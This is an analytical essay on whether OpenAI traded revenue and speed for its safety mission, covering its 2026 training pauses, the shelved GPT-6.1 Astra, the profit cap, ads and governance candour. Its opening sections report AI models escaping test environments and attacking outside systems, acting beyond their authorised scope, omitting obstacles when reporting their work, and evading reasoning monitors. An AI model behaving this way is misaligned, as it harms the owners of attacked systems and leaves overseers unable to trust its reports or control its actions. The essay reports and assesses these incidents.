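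OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure for either. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, so commercial projects had to wait.

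Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. That judgment came 25 days after the first warning. Ordinary users would get Astra soon, but at first only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities.

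OpenAI's own tests suggest that it used the time well. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tempted both models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations. OpenAI's tests and the institute's measured different things. OpenAI had also designed one of its tests around the July incident, so Astra's good score on that test is reassuring mainly about that kind of failure.

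The next failure came on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off. Mint reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had written that staff should pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, OpenAI took much longer than its rule allowed. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

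That pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the meantime, it had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. OpenAI used vast computing power for such testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access, and it intends to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

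On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it had scored worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Mint explained that OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up on hard tasks, but the more persistent model was also more willing to act without permission.

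OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore delayed the upgrade by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1.

### How the cases score

| Case | Real cost | Mission reason at the time | No outside compulsion | No equally good commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release (2019) | Small; OpenAI had nothing to sell | Yes | Yes | Partly; the delay brought publicity |
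| GPT-4, months of testing (2022–23) | Yes, up to seven months | Yes | Yes | Partly; the work also improved the product |
| 20% of computing power (2023) | Promised, reportedly never paid | Yes | Yes | Partly; the promise helped recruitment |
| GPT-4o, testing in about a week (2024) | No; OpenAI reportedly put the date first | No | Yes | No; it launched a day before Google's event |
| Open-weight model (2025) | Small; three weeks on a free model | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
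| Two-week pause and held run (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly; scrutiny but no order | Partly; another breach would have hurt business |
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions (September 2026) | Some; fewer customers for a strong feature | Yes | Partly | Partly; misuse could bring lawsuits |
| September pause (2026) | Yes, 11 days | Yes | Partly | Partly; OpenAI had a security hole to fix |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (2026) | Yes, up to seven weeks | Yes | Partly | Partly; customers dislike agents that misreport their work |

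No case gets a clear yes in every column. Among the cases before 2026, GPT-4 comes closest. The strongest 2026 case is probably GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI shelved a finished product that had a planned release date, while the other pauses mostly affected training that customers never see.

### How much the 2026 delays count

OpenAI's delays in August and September all came after its models had harmed outsiders, some of whom learned of it late. By then, even a company that cared only about profit would have had reasons to stop. OpenAI's models were escaping their test environments, the next breach might have hit a customer, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's evaluation agents in the three weeks before the August announcement.

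OpenAI was also under political pressure. The office of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman, published an account of OpenAI's August controls alongside an explanation of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on the risks of such models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives met President Trump. This pressure weakens the evidence but doesn't cancel it, because no official is known to have ordered any of the delays, and OpenAI had easier ways to impress the White House than cancelling a flagship release.

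Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August. A company loses less ground by pausing if its closest rival pauses too, and two companies stopping in the same summer suggests that shared circumstances explain part of what each did. But four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that it needed no pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI could not count on Anthropic to slow down, and both companies were expecting to go public.

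OpenAI released a new, cheaper model within days of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. That made the sacrifice smaller, because customers still had a reason to stay. But a weaker model can pass tests that a stronger one fails, so withholding every model because one failed would ignore the differences between them without being more careful.

OpenAI's November release is a more serious problem for its defenders. One of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was the way it reported its work, yet seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra with a related weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read a model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 may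 still report far more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, and OpenAI disclosed the weakness in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Even so, the episode suggests that OpenAI sets its standard for release partly by judgment and can move it.

OpenAI had reasons to hurry the November release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promoted the new models for professional work at lower cost. The $1.25 trillion valuation is well above the $852 billion of March, so the delays apparently did not deter investors much. OpenAI ended November well short of its own revenue outlook, but it has published nothing that shows whether the delays contributed.

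Staffing is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is right, OpenAI disbanded the team in the same month that its models broke into other companies. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, so it should count for little either way. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August, but gave no figure to compare with the 2023 promise.

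OpenAI did publish one figure. In the August account, it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is separate from OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of all the computing power it had secured to research on controlling future systems. Monitoring is a running expense of using present systems. If the monitored work took 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 6. That is still a real expense, and it applies to every training run and test with tools for OpenAI's strongest models. But a careful profit-seeking company would accept it too, just as the owner of a chemical plant would pay inspectors.

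Outside checks on that monitoring have had mixed results. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

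In OpenAI's favour, it acted on a rule it had written before it needed one. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model at the Critical level. Altman referred to that kind of commitment in August, when he wrote that OpenAI had "always said" it would act if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI could have tried to use the clause about careless rivals to avoid this requirement, but neither of its long accounts of Astra mentions doing so. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have fixed its test environments, which it had to do anyway, and kept the largest run on schedule.

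The August pause and the shelving together are moderate evidence that people with authority at OpenAI will still give up speed for safety. They don't outweigh the reports about GPT-4o and the 20% promise, because those reports cover periods when OpenAI was free to choose and nobody outside was watching.

### What a pause before any incident would have shown

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every training run with tools, or had cut off internet access during training, and had accepted weeks of delay. Nobody outside the company would have been harmed yet, so fear of lawsuits would explain little. Lawmakers would have had no breach to point to, and Anthropic would have had no reason to slow down at the same time. A company drifting towards profit would have been very unlikely to accept that delay, so even a shorter pause then would have been much stronger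 evidence against drift than all the pauses of the summer.

In August OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run with tools. It could have covered them all before July, when doing so would have taken about the same share of computing power as after. That is easy to say in hindsight, and OpenAI may honestly have thought the uncovered runs were harmless. That excuse is much weaker for the weeks between July and September. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's testing agents later found flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI blocked internet access during frontier training only after another model had got out.

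Outsiders may not believe that an early pause was made for safety. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 before anyone had misused it, and some researchers saw the decision as marketing. A pause is more convincing if the company says beforehand which test result would trigger it and reports afterwards how many weeks and how much computing power it gave up.

By that standard, the decision of 7 August is the best thing OpenAI has done. OpenAI acted on test results, under a threshold it had published, before Astra harmed anybody. The decision came weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have made it in a calmer year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. If the new version drops the clause about careless rivals and names the results that would stop a training run,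 OpenAI will find it harder to keep going the next time a model reaches a threshold without anyone outside noticing.

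## Whether OpenAI gave up revenue for its mission

The four conditions for a costly delay also apply to giving up revenue. A decision counts only if OpenAI gave up real income, stated a mission reason at the time, could not have been forced into it by anyone outside, and had no commercial motive that explains the choice equally well. Its largest promise of this kind was the profit cap, which for more than six years limited how much investors could take out of the company.

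### How the profit cap worked

The cap was a multiple of the amount invested. In TechCrunch's 2019 example, a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, or 100 times the original sum. If it earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

Only the first investors had the 100-times limit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples because they were taking less risk. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which interprets this as referring to new investments. Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that different investors were entitled to different shares of OpenAI's future profits. The profit cap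 was therefore a set of private contracts, most of whose terms the public never saw.

Critics doubted from the start that the cap would matter. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes the Observer's view that the cap was "so high that it might as well not exist". That was a fair guess in 2019, but it looks wrong now. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth about $3 billion, they would have reached the cap of 100 times their money at $300 billion, and OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it removed the caps. Without a cap, a $10 million stake would by then have been worth nearly $1.7 billion. Later funding rounds diluted such stakes, perhaps enough to keep them under the cap, but the cap was clearly within reach.

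OpenAI had apparently agreed to raise its profit caps before it removed them. The Economist and The Information reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI never acknowledged. At that rate, a $1 billion cap would reach $6.2 billion after ten years and $38 billion after twenty. Very few investments grow by 20% a year for that long, so the nonprofit would have become steadily less likely to receive any of the returns above the cap.

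In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would replace its capped-profit structure with one in which everyone held ordinary stock. In his letter to staff, published by OpenAI, he wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do".

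Competition is a weaker reason for the change than it sounds. It makes enormous profits less likely, and a cap that investors don't expect to reach shouldn't put many of them off. The complexity of the contracts is a better reason, since a new investor could hardly value a share without knowing what everyone else could claim. But OpenAI could have solved that by setting one cap for everybody, and it didn't explain in either announcement why that wouldn't have worked.

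Investors were also pressing for change. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, they could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its deadlines for ending nonprofit control. OpenAI had agreed to those terms.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

The nonprofit gave up its claim to the excess profits in exchange for a 26% stake. Which was worth more depends on how much investors could have taken before reaching their caps. The best public figures come from documents described in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune. Microsoft would recover its $13 billion investment and then earn up to $92 billion in profit. Other investors and employees could earn up to about $150 billion, bringing the total to about $255 billion. For most of the time until Microsoft reached its limit, it would take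 49% of the profits, the other investors and employees would take another 49%, and the nonprofit would get 2%.

Suppose investors and employees can claim a total of $255 billion under their profit caps. Once the profit OpenAI has paid out is well above that total, the nonprofit gets everything beyond it under the caps. With the stake, the nonprofit gets 26% of all the profit paid out. The caps are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI ever pays out more than about $345 billion ($255 billion ÷ 0.74).

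But the $255 billion dates from early 2023, and OpenAI raised much more afterwards. If the investors who committed $46.6 billion in 2024 and 2025 had accepted caps of ten times their money, C would rise by $466 billion to $721 billion, and two annual increases of 20% would take it to about $1 trillion. The table compares both totals with the stake. It assumes that the company's value equals all its future payouts, that the stake stays at 26%, and that the Foundation's warrant for extra shares pays nothing. It also ignores when the money arrives.

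| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under caps totalling $255 billion | Nonprofit's share under caps totalling $1 trillion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | About $4 billion | Little | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $245 billion | Little | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $745 billion | Little | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

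OpenAI announced that Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion at the recapitalisation, which values the whole company at $500 billion. At that value, the nonprofit either lost heavily or gained a lot from the exchange, depending on contracts that OpenAI has not published.

The stake is better for the mission if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary successful company. It also gives the Foundation something it can sell now, whereas under the caps the nonprofit would have been paid last and might have waited decades. Taylor emphasised this when he wrote that the Foundation had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Money for safety research is probably worth more before AGI than after, so getting it earlier is the strongest mission argument for the exchange.

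The caps are much better for the nonprofit than the stake if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it hopes for. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and the caps would have sent nearly all of the excess to a charity. In the $5 trillion row, the nonprofit gets at least 80% of the value under the caps and 26% with the stake. Because of its tenfold condition, the warrant pays out only if the company is worth over $5 trillion. To make up the difference at that value, the warrant would have to roughly triple the Foundation's holding, and other shareholders are unlikely to have agreed to that.

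The profit cap therefore met the first three conditions in 2019. It made capital harder to raise, OpenAI gave a mission reason for it, and nobody had required it. It only partly met the fourth, because the promise to limit profit helped OpenAI recruit idealistic researchers into a for-profit company. No such limit has applied since October 2025, so the cap now counts mainly as a sacrifice that OpenAI withdrew when it became expensive.

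### Products that OpenAI held back

In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He replied that OpenAI hadn't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December.

Altman didn't strictly contradict himself, because written erotica is different from an avatar designed to keep lonely people talking. He defended the new policy on the principle of treating adults as adults. OpenAI then postponed the feature, and in the spring of 2026 press reports said that the company had shelved it with no new date. The plan still weakens his example, because he could have named any sacrifice OpenAI had made, and he chose one that it was prepared to partly undo within weeks.

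Voice Engine is a better example of OpenAI giving up revenue. The tool, announced on 29 March 2024, could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave access only to a small group of partners because of the risk of fraud and impersonation, which it considered especially serious in an election year. No regulator had told it to wait, and it gave up some customers because other companies were already selling similar tools. The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI was already using the same technology for the preset voices in ChatGPT and in the service it sells to developers. It also had a commercial reason for caution, since a scandal over a cloned politician would have hurt its business.

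OpenAI made the opposite choice about watermarking ChatGPT's text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had had a working watermark for about a year but had not released it. The watermark slightly changes how the model picks words, leaving a pattern that software can detect but readers don't notice. It was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, and teachers could have used it to catch cheating. But in a survey of users, nearly a third said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

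OpenAI confirmed that it had the watermarking method and gave other reasons for withholding it. It said that people could defeat the watermark by running the text through a translator or another model, and that it might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. Both are real problems, but they didn't make a release impossible, since Google has put a similar watermark in text from its Gemini chatbot. The episode is fairly good evidence that OpenAI gave its user numbers a lot of weight in a decision about a public benefit.

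In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had made the model flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI began the withdrawal within three days and published two explanations. The update had done well in trials with users, so removing it may have reduced engagement somewhat. But screenshots of absurd praise were already circulating, so a company interested only in profit would have acted too.

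The launch of that update is more revealing than its withdrawal. In its second explanation, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because users in its trials seemed to like it. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse. *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, by The Decoder, relays a report that engagement metrics were influencing how OpenAI tuned its models, although its researchers were supposed to work separately from the rest of the company.

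OpenAI also gave up a popular product in 2026 when it stopped offering video generation. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company didn't have enough computing power even for its two main priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Dropping video generation was therefore a sensible business decision, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI would give up money for its mission.

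### Advertising and military work

Altman told an interviewer in March 2024 that he liked ChatGPT's simple business model, saying "I know I'm not the product". In June 2025 he said that OpenAI had no current plans for ads, and that letting payments change the chatbot's answers would destroy users' trust. OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States the next month, for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. By the end of November the advertising business was bringing in $3 billion a year, the company told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times. That is about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

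Altman had said he disliked advertising but had not promised to avoid it, so the reversal is weaker evidence of drift than the removal of the profit cap. He did set one firm limit, that money must not influence the answers. OpenAI says it keeps to this limit, labels advertisements and separates them from the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* sets a further standard, that anything which makes money but adds no value "does not belong". Every advertiser believes its advertisements add value, so that standard excludes almost nothing. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI keeps to its limit by comparing answers to the same shopping questions with and without advertisements, though subtler effects on how long people keep chatting would be harder to detect.

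Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. Feldman and colleagues recount that the company deleted that language without drawing attention to it. OpenAI kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as defending software against attack, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, on defence against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

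These sums are small for OpenAI. At its current revenue, $200 million is less than two days' sales, so turning the contract down would have cost it little. That suggests OpenAI accepted it for reasons other than money, perhaps because Altman thinks democratic governments should have the best AI, or because political allies in Washington are useful.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government stopped doing business with it. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work. It said that its contract ruled out the same uses, and it tightened the wording after Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic. If the limits hold, OpenAI kept most of the substance of what Anthropic had defended, but only Anthropic had shown that it would lose a customer over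 them.

### The case that revenue pays for the mission

OpenAI's best defence, the cross-subsidy defence, is that refusing revenue would itself have failed its mission. Donors gave it a total of $130.5 million, and its annual revenue is now nearly 400 times that. Research on controlling the most advanced models requires access to such models, which cost billions to train. Revenue pays part of that bill and attracts investors who pay the rest. It also helps support a chatbot that more than 1.2 billion people use every week, most of them without paying.

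Brockman made this argument to Fortune in 2019. He said OpenAI would license some of its technology to pay for its work towards AGI, but would refuse any licence contrary to the mission. The defence therefore needs some evidence that OpenAI refused sales.

Brockman's memo to staff of 3 December 2026 is the clearest statement of the same defence after seven years of selling. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) quotes it at length from a copy seen by CNBC. He replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's north star. He wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build for people who could pay before it could "bring it to everyone", and that their money would help make the same abilities cheaper and more widely available. He told staff to resist any business pressures "which get in the way of the mission".

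Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, describes OpenAI's new measure, time-discounted revenue, as near-term revenue, which is only partly right. The measure includes future income but gives it less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 earned in two years counts as $83 today, and at 50% it counts as $44. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its rate. Brockman's six-month planning horizon suggests the rate is high, although he made exceptions for long-term projects such as drug development.

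In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers had used "North Star" for the mission. Brockman was writing about business metrics, not replacing the mission with revenue as some headlines might suggest. One of his examples is more worrying. He wrote that if the same marketing or computing power would win more users in one region but more expected revenue in another, OpenAI should favour the second, all else being equal. That is a direct instruction to put richer customers ahead of a larger number of people. Earlier in 2026 Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had told the podcast All-In that the mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

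Brockman's rule can still serve poorer users if the extra revenue later pays for cheaper access. Otherwise, it is drift rather than cross-subsidy. The free version of ChatGPT doesn't show which it is, because OpenAI has a good commercial reason to offer one. Semafor's *Why OpenAI's slowdown isn't as bad as it looks* (2026) argued that winning users mattered more to the company than sales, since the chatbot might become the place where people run their whole digital lives. OpenAI also now shows free users advertisements.

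### What the accounts would have to show

A cross-subsidy needs a surplus, but OpenAI as a whole loses money. Constantin reports that the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, so a third of revenue is left after the direct cost of serving users. That would be about $17 billion on annual revenue of $50 billion. Customers would then cover roughly a quarter of everything else OpenAI spends, and investors the rest. This is a rough upper estimate, because revenue was lower for most of the year.

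OpenAI's revenue contributes to research, but at present the money for its mission comes mainly from investors who expect a return. The defence could still hold, since a young company can lose money for years before it earns a surplus, but it depends on OpenAI earning that surplus later. The Financial Times reported in September, according to Sacra, that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI has also committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If revenue falls short, managers will have to cut something, and safety research and free access bring in less than products do.

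Before outsiders could confirm the cross-subsidy, OpenAI would have to publish revenue and costs separately for subscribers, businesses, advertisers and free users. If subscribers and businesses brought in more than they cost, and free users cost more than their advertisements brought in, money would be flowing from paying customers to free users, as OpenAI claims. If advertising covered the cost of free users, free access would be an ordinary business line.

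The accounts would then have to show where the surplus went, separating safety research from other research in both dollars and computing power over several years. Suppose, using invented figures, that the surplus from paying customers rose from $5 billion to $15 billion while spending on safety research stayed at $500 million. The added surplus would then have paid for more commercial growth. If safety spending had risen to $2 billion, OpenAI could fairly claim a cross-subsidy, although that wouldn't show that $2 billion was enough. OpenAI would also need to report how many months pass before an ability it sells reaches people who don't pay, and whether that gap is shrinking.

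OpenAI also cannot spend all of its revenue, because it shares some with Microsoft. In May 2026, Reuters relayed a report, which it could not verify, that OpenAI would share up to $38 billion over the life of their agreement.

The share listing will help with only some of this. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish audited accounts, including its total research spending and usually its revenue by line of business. Accounting rules don't require it to separate spending on safety research from spending on making AI more capable, so OpenAI would have to volunteer that breakdown.

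OpenAI may also have given up more revenue for its mission than is publicly known, because companies rarely announce the business they turn down. Refused customers have little reason to talk about it, and a product that managers reject in a meeting leaves no public trace. OpenAI may have declined contracts worth far more than Voice Engine. But it has good reason to publicise refusals that make it look principled, and it announced Voice Engine and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update itself. The lack of other announcements is therefore weak evidence that it made few large refusals. OpenAI could provide better evidence in the yearly mission report that California requires by giving the number, type and approximate value of the contracts it refused on mission grounds, without naming customers.

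## Whether changes were disclosed and honestly justified

OpenAI doesn't have to account for the contracts it turns down, but it should account for changes to its promises, because donors, staff and the public may have relied on them. A change passes the disclosure test if OpenAI announced it before it took effect, told the people with a right to object, gave them the same reasons it gave in private, and left a way to reverse it.

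Who has a right to object depends on the change. That right belongs mainly to the nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general of California and Delaware when OpenAI alters its structure, and to the owner of a computer system when one of OpenAI's models breaks into it.

An organisation that is adapting can usually be open about its changes, because people who care about the mission might accept its real reason, even if telling them leads to some argument and delay. A drifting organisation gains more by announcing changes late or giving a nobler reason, because its real reason would strengthen the objections.

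Secrecy also has innocent uses. OpenAI did not want to show Google its plans, and since Musk sued in 2024 its lawyers have had good reason to vet anything it publishes about its past. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of adapting companies and 60% of drifting ones would hide a certain change when no rivals or litigants were watching. Learning that a company hid it would then raise the probability of drift from 50% to 75%. With rivals and litigants watching, the figures might be 60% and 80%, and the same discovery would raise the probability only to 57%. Litigation also makes openness less informative, since a company that publishes old emails to win a case has a motive besides candor.

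### The for-profit talks of 2017 and 2018

Three weeks before the founders announced a nonprofit in December 2015, Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. By July 2017, Brockman and Sutskever also doubted the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sketched a plan to start a for-profit in 2018. Talks about the for-profit collapsed in September 2017. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk had demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of CEO.

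The public learned of this more than six years later. In March 2024, days after Musk sued, OpenAI published a first set of emails to show that he had endorsed raising far more money (Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024)). It published a second set that December. The emails support OpenAI's main point, that Musk wanted a for-profit too, but OpenAI selected them for that purpose.

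The founders were less secretive inside the organisation. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported in September 2017 that almost all the staff had heard that the for-profit plan was cancelled. She wrote that Altman was bothered by how much Brockman and Sutskever had told the team. She also mentioned that "Holden", apparently Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI director who ran a large charitable funder, was irked by the plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. So some of the people with a right to object could do so in time.

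OpenAI's conduct the following spring is harder to defend. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit. On 25 March Zilis reported that Altman was designing an investment for large companies, with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. OpenAI published its Charter about two weeks later. On 23 April Zilis wrote that Altman wanted to move on a first funding round within four to six weeks.

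The Charter mentioned a need for resources but not investors. A prospective donor or employee who read it that April could not have known that OpenAI was preparing to offer investors a capped return. The messages about the capped investment come from court files, and OpenAI left them out of both of its own releases.

Secrecy during a negotiation is normal, and the plan could easily have fallen through, as a proposal to sell digital tokens had that winter. OpenAI's private reasons also matched the ones it later gave in public. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that progress depended on computing power and that AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. Nothing in the emails suggests that the cost argument was a pretext.

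OpenAI's public and private reasons for openness match less well. In January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The public had heard mainly that sharing research would benefit everybody. Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact checker, conceding that giving research away might not be best in the longer term. So OpenAI was fairly open about the fact that it would likely share less later, but less open about recruitment as a motive for sharing.

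In an email of 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman also raised concerns about candour, including their own. They admitted, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." They told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and that they could not fully trust his judgement. Six years later Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman.

### The 2019 announcement

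OpenAI announced its capped-profit company on 11 March 2019, after creating it, so donors who objected could no longer prevent it. Five days earlier, Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement and told him that OpenAI had already raised the first funding round and was discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

In other respects, OpenAI was unusually frank in the announcement. It explained the cap, the duty to the Charter and the voting rules for directors with a stake, and warned that it might revise the arrangement. Altman's private statement that investors understood "they should never expect a profit" matched OpenAI's public description of the warnings in its paperwork.

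OpenAI did remove one awkward admission, which would have been very useful to critics of the 2024 plan. In the draft, it wrote that it had considered becoming a for-profit but feared this would mean giving up its mission. In the published post, it wrote instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

OpenAI was much less open about later changes to the cap. When it agreed to let investors' caps rise by 20% a year, the public found out from the press.

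### A promise to show its documents

American charities must state on their tax forms whether they let the public see their governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy. The law does not require them to share all of these. From its founding, however, OpenAI said in its filings that any member of the public could review them, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, which reports on a WIRED investigation.

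WIRED asked for the documents in December 2023, and OpenAI refused. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the policy had changed in 2022 to match industry standards. OpenAI had therefore dropped the promise about a year before anyone outside noticed, and explained the change only when a reporter asked.

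OpenAI gave a poor reason for withholding the documents. It appealed to industry standards, but it had asked for trust partly because it was not an ordinary company. Competitors would have learned nothing about its models from its conflict-of-interest rules. The refusal also came weeks after the struggle over Altman's dismissal, when outsiders most needed to know what rules bound the directors. Some documents remained public, including the founding certificate, which California's charity registry holds, and the tax forms.

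### The board's complaint about Altman

When the directors fired Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", they gave no example. Staff and investors demanded one over the next few days, but the directors still offered none in public, which made it easy for his supporters to dismiss the accusation that he had withheld information.

More came out under oath during the Musk trial in spring 2026. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning his honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune (2026)). Sutskever had thought about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In recorded testimony, another former director blamed Altman for a toxic culture of lying (Atkins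 (2026)).

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, gave the most useful testimony because hers was specific. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Altman had told Murati the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati answered no. She also described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

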